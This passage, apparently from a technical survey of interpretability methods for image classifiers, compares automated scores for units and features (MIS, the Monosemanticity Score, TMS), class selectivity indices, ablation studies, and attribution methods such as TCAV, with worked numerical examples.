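The first bracket compares the queries with the strong references, and the second compares them with the weak ones. In the example above, the brackets are 0.27 and 0.20. If we replaced the strong references with images equally similar to both queries, the first bracket would be zero, but the second would still give a probability of σ(0.20 / 0.16) ≈ 0.78. A unit could get this score even if its references showed nothing about what activates it.

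Fitting the constant to human answers doesn't remove the problem, because people used elimination too. A high correlation with human scores doesn't rule it out either, since elimination can raise the human and automatic scores together.

The effect could matter for comparisons between networks. In Colin and colleagues' control experiment, the baseline for ResNet-50 was 6.4 points higher than the one for ViT-B/32, which is more than half of the 11-point range of average MIS across all 835 networks. The effect on MIS may differ in size, but an evaluator can measure it with little computation by recalculating the score with mid-range images as the strong references.

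### Two scores for how alike the top images are

The interpretability index, which Klindt and colleagues used in 2023 to compare channels with cluster directions, is simpler. It averages the similarity between a unit's five top images:

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k), \qquad M = 5$$

Their published formula divides by $M$ and includes each image's similarity to itself, which changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of units. They mostly used LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in several layers of an ordinary classifier.

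To check LPIPS against people, the researchers used it to answer the forced-choice test by selecting the query closest to any of the nine strong references. This method left out the weak references, so it couldn't use elimination. The LPIPS choices matched people's moderately well in the first two stages of a ResNet50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The match was worse in later stages, so the researchers limited their main analysis to an early layer. This is a serious restriction because units that respond to objects tend to be in the later layers.

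The Monosemanticity Score uses every image in a dataset instead of the top five. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the score is

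$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

A pair of images counts for a lot only if both strongly activate the unit. Suppose two parrots have rescaled activations of 1 and 0.9, a telephone has 0.1 and a chair has 0. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the telephone. The score is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.09 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1 + 0.09} \approx 0.68$$

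The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give 0.12 here, and almost zero for any feature active on few images. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the researchers must have divided by the total weight.

The score was tested on 1,000 pairs of units, mostly sparse autoencoder features. For each pair, three people saw each unit's 16 top images and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs, but for only 56% of those whose scores differed by less than 0.1. This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity as people see it. But people were asked only about similarity, so the test doesn't show whether they could predict or describe the units.

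### A problem with units that are rarely silent

The Monosemanticity Score can be misleadingly low for a unit that is at least slightly active on most images. For example, a unit might have a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 photographs of parrots and 0.5 on the other 49,950 images in a dataset. If any two parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs of images have a similarity of 0.01, the unit scores only about 0.01, even though its top images are all parrots, because the other pairs are so numerous. If its activation on the other images were 0, it would score 0.9.

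This probably explains why the scores of raw neurons barely varied in Pach and colleagues' data. In each layer of CLIP they tested, the scores averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. A thousand neurons are unlikely to all be equally hard to interpret. More likely, the score is close to the average similarity between pairs of images in the dataset, regardless of the neuron.

A convolutional channel averaged over positions can have the same problem, since its average is rarely exactly zero even after a ReLU. Sparse autoencoder features are zero for most images by design, so the Monosemanticity Score is biased towards them in any comparison with channels. The interpretability index and MIS avoid this bias because they use only the images that produce a unit's most extreme activations.

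### When resemblance is misleading

All three scores assume that a unit is interpretable if another network rates the images that strongly activate it as similar. This assumption can fail when the images share something abstract. A zebra, a striped shirt and a barcode might have a pairwise similarity of only 0.2, which would give a unit that detects stripes a low interpretability index. MIS is less strict, because it only requires the strong references to resemble the right query more than the weak ones do. But it would also underrate the unit if the similarity network gave little weight to stripes.

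The opposite error is to give units high scores for something trivial. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 had an average MIS above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A high score is correct in one sense, since people can easily predict which images will activate a unit that prefers blue. But it doesn't show that the network has learned anything, so it's worth scoring an untrained copy for comparison.

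The scores also cannot separate features that usually occur together, such as feathers and beaks, because a unit's top images look alike whichever feature activates it.

MIS can also be high for a polysemantic unit. Suppose half of the strong references are cats and half are cars, and the strongly activating query is another cat. If its similarity is 0.6 to cats and 0.2 to everything else, its average similarity to the strong references is 0.4. If the weakly activating query has a similarity of 0.2 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, the gap is 0.4 and the probability is 0.92. The average similarity between the top images would be much lower than for a unit that responds only to cats. A high MIS isn't evidence that a unit represents a single concept, because MIS estimates predictability rather than how uniform the images are, which the other two scores measure.

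### Changing the judge changes the score

The Monosemanticity Score also depends heavily on which network produces the embeddings. In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński reported in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that scores were highest with CLIP, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. CLIP and BLIP2 were trained on images and text, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone.

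They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a network's embeddings to point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. If even unrelated images have a similarity of 0.52, a unit can score about 0.5 without being selective.

Pach and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They scored the same units in the last layer of a CLIP transformer with two different judges:

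| Units | Average score, DINOv2 as judge | Average score, CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Features of an autoencoder four times as wide | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The raw neurons score twice as high with CLIP as the autoencoder features do with DINOv2, so a fixed pass mark, such as 0.4, would be meaningless. A partial remedy is to subtract the baseline $b$, the average similarity of two random images, and divide by the largest possible gain, $1 - b$. If we use the raw neurons' scores to estimate the baselines, the features score 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, which are much closer than before.

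The choice of judge matters less for ranking units. In the human study, the two judges agreed with people about equally often. But there are exceptions, especially if the judge is the network under test. Filus and Pokuciński show examples from CLIP in which a feature's top images look diverse to a person but are close together in CLIP's embeddings, so CLIP can hardly provide an independent check on its own features.

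### Comparing images by their active features

Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no outside judge. It describes each image by the set of autoencoder features that are active on it, where "active" means above the feature's average activation on the training data. If $B_i$ and $B_j$ are the sets for two images that activate a feature $k$, the score is the average overlap between such sets:

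$$\mathrm{TMS}_k = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}\right]$$

The average is estimated from up to 1,000 random pairs of images. Suppose a "wings" feature is active on two images. The first also activates "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and the second "beak", "feathers" and "branch". The images share three of five features, so this pair contributes 0.6.

For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the correlation between TMS and the Monosemanticity Score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The DINOv3 model was a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), but it hadn't been trained as a classifier.

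In one DINOv3 example, the Monosemanticity Score ranked a feature that mixed animals, textures, boats and food above one that mixed islands and musical instruments. TMS ranked them the other way around, which seems more sensible, though neither feature is easy to interpret.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of an intervention. They trained a simple classifier on each autoencoder's features, removed the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. With four features removed, the fall in accuracy had these correlations with each autoencoder's average score:

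| Network | TMS | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

TMS was clearly better only for CLIP, where anisotropy is greatest. The autoencoders' settings may partly explain all the correlations, since autoencoders that allowed fewer active features often had both higher scores and larger drops in accuracy.

TMS still relies on resemblance, but uses the autoencoder to measure it. A feature that responds to red in cars, apples and road signs would probably score low, because the images share little else. One that responds to an irrelevant background could score high if the same objects usually appear in front of it. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, to catch features that merely tend to be active together. They did not compare TMS with human judgements. The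 method also doesn't suit ordinary channels, because many of them would count as active on a large share of images.

### When to use people

An automatic score is enough to decide which units to look at first. MIS is the best choice for a convolutional classifier because its validation included convolutional networks and measured how well people could predict units' responses. It can also rank units within a layer, as long as small differences in score aren't given much weight.

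Claims about how many units in a layer are interpretable require human testing, but MIS can reduce the number of units people have to test. Suppose the average MIS of a layer's 512 channels is 0.86. People test a random 40 of them, and the human scores are on average 0.03 below the MIS of the same channels. Subtracting this difference from 0.86 gives a corrected estimate of 0.83 for the layer. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.80, people need to test only about 36% as many units as they would without MIS to get the same precision, because 1 − 0.80² = 0.36.

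Human tests are also important for images unlike those used to build the similarity network. DreamSim's scores agree with people's judgments on everyday photographs, but they may not reflect the differences that matter to a radiologist in lung scans.

The need is greatest once someone has optimized a network or an autoencoder for the score. *MonoLoss* (2026), for example, builds on the Monosemanticity Score to propose a training objective for monosemantic features. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimizing for an imperfect measure could produce networks that score very well but remain hard for people to understand.

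A second automatic measure can catch some of these failures if it doesn't use the same embeddings. Jacquier and colleagues used the Monosemanticity Score to choose the strength of the penalty in their autoencoders, then checked the result against ImageNet labels. For each feature, they calculated the share of activating images that belonged to the most common class. The average share rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for the ImageNet-trained transformer with $k = 32$, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the embeddings. However, this check favours features that follow ImageNet's classes over those that respond to a colour, texture or part shared by many classes.

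## Checking what a unit contributes to classification

A unit may be easy to describe and predict even if it contributes little to the network's output. Descriptions and predictions concern what activates the unit, while the class scores also depend on how heavily later layers weight it and whether other units carry the same information. Researchers usually test a unit's contribution by ablating it, or switching it off. Much of the research is about whether the units that respond mainly to one class, which are often the easiest to describe, are also the most important for classification.

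### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience to measure how strongly a unit prefers one class. They average a channel's activation map to one number per image, then average that number over the images of each class. The index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

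where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give the figures for a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". Its average activation was 157.6 on photographs of buses and 15.2 on other photographs, so its selectivity is

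$$\frac{157.6 - 15.2}{157.6 + 15.2} \approx 0.82$$

This unit often responds to things other than buses, even though it sounds selective for them. It was active on 49% of the other photographs, and only 53 of its 100 top-activating images showed a bus.

The index can be high for a unit that responds to many classes, because $\mu_{-\max}$ averages over every class except the top one. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 10 on 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 on the others. Then $\mu_{-\max}$ is only 0.19, and the selectivity is 0.96. Real units behave similarly. One unit in AlexNet had a selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

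The index can also be high for a unit that responds to only one image, because only that image's class then has an average activation above zero. Conversely, the index is close to 0 for a unit that is active on every image but always slightly more active for one class than for any other, even though the unit separates that class perfectly.

### Supposed object detectors

Gale and colleagues compared several measures on AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They examined 233 channels in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the two hidden layers after it. One measure was precision, the share of a unit's 60 top-activating images that belong to a single class. NeuronEval calls this recall. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if a similar score exceeded 0.75.

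In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. People's impressions could also differ from the measurements. Participants saw dogs in the synthetic images for one convolutional channel, and its top photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

Even a unit that scores well on both measures can be a poor detector. These are the figures for unit 1199 in the first of the two hidden layers, which seems to respond to monarch butterflies:

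| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 (59 of the top 60 images) |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Hit rate with the cut-off at the top 60 images | 0.05 (59 of 1,241 monarchs) |
| Monarch photographs with an activation of zero | 72 of 1,241 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |

Informedness is the hit rate (the share of monarch images above a cut-off) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of other images above it). Maximum informedness is the value at the cut-off where this difference is largest.

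The hit rate of 0.05 is about as high as the cut-off allows. Only 60 images can be above it, so even a perfect detector would find less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs. The result does show that precision does not measure how a unit responds to the other 95%. A stricter test is to count the monarchs that activate a unit more strongly than every image from other classes. For the best unit in the network, 8% of monarchs met this standard.

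Lowering the cut-off captures more monarchs but also many other images. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the best cut-off were not monarchs. This figure depends heavily on how rare monarchs are, since other images outnumber them by about 580 to 1. If a unit responded to every monarch and only 1% of the other images, about 85% of the images it responded to would still not be monarchs. The informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other images exceeded the cut-off.

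The results for newer networks were similar. Gale and colleagues tested 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, from one VGG-16 and two GoogLeNets, and found that no unit had more than 58 bus images among its top 100. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the best bus score had no bus images in its top 100. ImageNet labels only one object per photograph, so some images labelled as something else may contain a bus, but that probably can't explain a count of zero.

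Part of the dispute is about the word "detector". In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call a VGG-16 unit an airplane detector because a simple cut-off on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. This is an informedness of 0.71, lower than the butterfly unit's. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by reporting the hit and false-alarm rates at a stated cut-off.

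### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network than less selective ones. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero (one whole activation map in the convolutional networks) and measured how much the error on test images increased.

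Higher selectivity did not predict greater damage from ablation. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective channels tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

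Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth could also distort the overall correlation, since selectivity increased with depth while the effect of ablation decreased. A fair comparison therefore needs units from the same layer.

*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective units reduced it. However, networks with both kinds of unit performed better than networks with only one kind. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing some groups of filters from VGG-19 raised its overall accuracy, although accuracy fell for most classes.

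### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet18 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

An AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class when removed individually, but overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point.

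Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. The two large drops caused by removing the bed unit therefore lower it by only

$$\frac{23 + 15}{365} \approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

If removing a unit made the network misclassify every bedroom image, those errors would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, and small gains on other classes could cancel the loss.

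In the same AlexNet, removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less but lower accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Both sides were therefore right about what they measured. A unit that helps many classes a little can affect average accuracy more than one that is vital to a single class.

This explains only part of the disagreement. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so losing one completely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be visible in the average. Another likely factor is batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet made the damage from removing single units less concentrated in particular classes.

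The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will also be large partly by chance. If ablation causes 26 new errors and corrects 6 old ones among a class's 200 images, accuracy falls by 10 points with a standard error of about 2.8 points. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the same drop could come from 7 new errors and 2 corrections, with a standard error of 6 points. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing channels did.

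What a unit responds to helps predict which class its removal would hurt most. A classifier trained on units from three AlexNets and tested on units from two others predicted this class correctly for 38% of units when it used their selectivity for each class, and for 39% when it used their overlap with labelled concepts. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. The prediction was still wrong for most units, so labelling a unit can't replace removing it and measuring the effect.

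### Twenty units for one class

Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 places. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on separate validation images, so chance effects in the ranking couldn't inflate the result.

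The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing these four units and of removing larger groups. Accuracy for ski resorts measures how well the network distinguishes them from all other places in a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. Guessing among all classes gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | All-class accuracy |
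|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each class, but it doesn't show that the remaining units contain no information about ski resorts. A network that never predicts "ski resort" gets 50% accuracy on the balanced test, so the ablation may only have pushed that class's score below those of competing classes.

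Units that were important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none. For example, snow helps to identify several kinds of place, so a unit that detects it can be both easy to describe and useful for several classes. Evaluators who look only for units that prefer a single class could miss such units.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding a term to the training objective:

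$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. The second contains $\mu_{SI}$, the average selectivity of the network's channels. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting and did not apply the second term to the output layer, because its units have to be selective.

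| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

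Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. For ResNet18, the decline was significant even at the weakest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest.

A network could reduce the selectivity of single channels by moving it to combinations of channels. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not just moved their selectivity. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed, so an evaluator who tested learned directions there might still find highly selective ones.

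These results are good evidence against judging a network by how many class-selective channels it has. A network with few of them can be as accurate or more accurate, and forcing a network to have more can ruin its accuracy. But the results don't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the selective units it has learned, since a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

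The results also don't show that networks can do without interpretable units, because a unit can be easy to understand without being highly selective for one class. For example, a unit that detects blue and responds equally to half of ImageNet's classes has a class selectivity of only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues warn that their findings on class selectivity may not apply to units selective for features.

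### Selectivity and predictions of brain activity

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested selective units with ablations that measured how well networks predict brain activity, not how well they classify images. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task.

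Dipani and Ratan Murty studied 35 trained networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They looked for units that responded more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category in a standard set of test images. They then used each network's activations to predict the responses of category-selective regions in people's brains. Removing the selective units hardly affected the predictions, while using only those units made them much worse. The information needed for the predictions was evidently spread across many units.

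The study is more directly useful as a warning about the label "selective". Testing the same network with different sets of images identified very different units as selective. These units also responded differently from the brain regions with the same preference. For example, the presence of people in a scene greatly reduced the response of the brain's scene region but had less effect on the networks' scene units. An evaluator who calls a channel "scene-selective" should therefore check it with more than one set of images, including contrasts such as scenes with and without people.

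### Pitfalls of ablation

Zero is a normal value for some units but not for others. The butterfly unit was zero on 83% of photographs, so switching it off puts it in its usual state. Switching off a unit that is almost always active gives the later layers an input that rarely occurred in training, and they may process it poorly. Part of the damage to classification would then come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of information.

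Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a channel's activation with its average did significantly more damage than setting it to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, possibly because a channel that is usually off but occasionally very active rarely takes its average value. Another option is to copy the channel's map from a randomly chosen image, which gives realistic values unrelated to the current picture.

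The result also depends on where in the layer the researcher makes the change. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weights and constant term to zero, whereas Morcos and colleagues fixed its activation. These methods can have different effects if batch normalization follows the convolution. Suppose a channel's output before normalization has a stored average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Zeroing the weights and constant term makes that output 0. Normalization then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +2. This switches the channel permanently on instead of off, unless the learned scale and shift happen to cancel the change.

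Redundancy can also make a unit look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which selectivity seemed unimportant when single units were removed, but seemed to help when many were removed together. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, can encourage this redundancy. Removing units in groups is a partial remedy. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class, that accuracy fell by about 28% after five units and more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

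Retraining a network after an ablation tests whether it can learn to manage without the missing part. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, did this with individual weights instead of whole units. After they removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below the original. Most of the lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully when they removed other parts of that 10%. A good recovery doesn't show that the original network made no use of the removed part.

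Finally, a large effect doesn't confirm the unit's label, a limitation that InterpScore's causal term shares. If removing a unit labeled "snow" hurts classification of ski resorts, the unit might detect snow, any large white area, or the outline of a slope, since all three are common in photographs of ski resorts. The evaluator has to change the image to find out which one the unit detects.

### Testing a unit's contribution

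For a channel labelled "snow", an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Before removing anything, write down which classes should suffer and which shouldn't. Ski resorts and glaciers should lose accuracy, for example, while kitchens should not.
2. Choose about 20 control channels from the same layer that have other labels but similar average activations and similar total weight. Matching the weight is important because Zhou and colleagues found that channels with larger weights tended to cause more damage, both overall and to single classes.
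3. Remove the snow channel and each control in turn, without retraining. Do this once with zeros and once with maps copied from random images. If the snow channel hurts the predicted classes more than all 20 controls do, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 21.
4. Report the change for every class as well as overall accuracy. If the results determine which classes or units to examine further, use new images for the final measurement.
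5. Remove all the channels that respond to snow together, and compare the effect with that of removing equally large groups of controls. A much larger effect than that of the single channel suggests redundancy.
6. Edit the photographs to replace snow with grass, and make a second version with an equally large change elsewhere. The channel's activation and the ski-resort score should fall more in the first version. Replacing the snow with white sand tests whether the channel merely responds to white areas.
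7. Run the edited photographs again with the snow channel's original map restored. Suppose the ski-resort score is 8 for the original photograph, 5 with grass, and 6.2 with grass and the restored map. The channel has recovered 1.2 of the 3 points lost, so about 40% of the effect of replacing the snow can be reversed through this channel alone.

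## Explaining single predictions from a layer

Restoring a channel's map shows what the channel did for one photograph, but it requires running the network separately for each channel. These runs are often unnecessary for the last convolutional layer, because a channel's contribution to a class score there is a simple product.

### Adding up the last layer

In ResNets and GoogLeNet, as in the small network described earlier, each class score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages:

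$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$$

Here $\bar a_k$ is the mean activation of channel $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The channel contributes $w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$ to the class score. No nonlinear step follows, so setting the channel to zero would change the score by exactly this amount. This calculation doesn't work for AlexNet and VGG-16, which have hidden fully connected layers between the last convolutional layer and the class scores.

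Suppose a network labels a photograph "bus", with "truck" in second place, and three of its channels have reliable labels:

| Channel | Mean activation | Weight for bus | Contribution to bus | Weight for truck | Contribution to truck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Window | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Grass | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
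| All others, with the constant | | | 3.5 | | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | 12.0 | | 9.0 | 3.0 |

The three labelled channels supply 8.5 of the 12.0 points for "bus", or about 71%. The wheel channel adds 3.0 points to "bus" but 3.6 to "truck", so it favours "truck" over "bus". Because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, the last column explains the decision better.

These contributions are measured relative to an activation of zero, which may not be typical. If the window channel's average activation over all photographs is 2.8, it adds 5.6 points to the "bus" score on average, so only 0.4 of the 6.0 points it adds here are specific to this photograph.

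Zhou and colleagues explained single predictions using units that Network Dissection had labelled. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum, on a network's last-layer activations. They then ranked the units by their contribution to the predicted class and highlighted the image regions where the top units were active. For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units detected a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. The classifier mislabelled another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", apparently because a table-detecting unit responded to the ground.

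The sum is exact for the classifier the researchers attached, but the original network may weight the same units differently for its own classes. A ranking also doesn't show how much of the score the top four units account for.

### Why earlier layers are harder

In earlier layers, a channel's contribution depends on what the other channels are doing. Suppose a later unit detects vehicles by combining a wheel channel $p$ and a window channel $q$:

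$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.6, then $v$ is 0.4. Removing either channel reduces $v$ to zero, so each seems to contribute 0.4, and the two contributions add up to twice the output. If $q$ were 0.1, $v$ would already be zero, and removing the wheel channel would change nothing, even though its activation $p$ would still be 0.8.

A common alternative is to multiply each activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. In the first case both gradients are 1, so the products are 0.8 and 0.6. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that in piecewise linear networks, such as those built from convolutions and ReLUs, these products add up to the class score if we disregard the constants. But the constants can be large. Here the products sum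 to 1.4, and the constant of −1 reduces the total to 0.4.

### Testing a concept with TCAV

Instead of dividing the score among channels, an evaluator can ask how sensitive it is to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter for "zebra":

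1. Choose a layer, and collect some images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and flatten the layer's output for each image into one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is the direction of length 1 that points straight across the boundary toward the striped images.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score $h$ rises as the layer's activations $f(x)$ move in that direction:

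$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In a layer with two activations, for example, a gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) give $S$ = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. If $S$ is positive for 84 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.84.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one GoogLeNet layer, this test filtered out a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. A statistically significant difference from 0.5 can still be very small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would pass the test.

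The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs with captions written in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture rather than the caption. TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. But 50 people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

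TCAV has two limitations as an explanation of a single prediction. First, the TCAV score describes a whole class and ignores the size of the effect, so $S(x)$ is the relevant number for one photograph. Second, $S(x)$ measures how much the class score would change if the image had slightly more of the concept, not how much the concept contributed to the prediction. For example, a photograph of a plain brown horse might have a large positive $S(x)$ for the concept "stripes" and the class "zebra" even though it contains no stripes.

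TCAV is also uninformative in the layer where the simple sum works, because the zebra score there is a fixed weighted sum of the activations and its gradient is the same for every image. Each run therefore gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, and an average such as 0.7 shows only that some runs gave 0 and others gave 1.

### One concept, different layers

TCAV results can also change with the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested the concept "striped" in several layers of a ResNet-50. The linear classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested, so the information was present in all of them. Results from one late block suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while results from earlier layers suggested that these classes weren't sensitive to stripes. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured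 shapes, two neighbouring layers produced opposite results about whether a cross made a class more or less likely.

To find out how common this is, the researchers calculated the share $p$ of layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs, then rescaled it:

$$\text{consistency} = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

The agreement score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, and 0.841 for the artificial images. But 14% of the ResNet-50 scores and 23% of the scores for the artificial images were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

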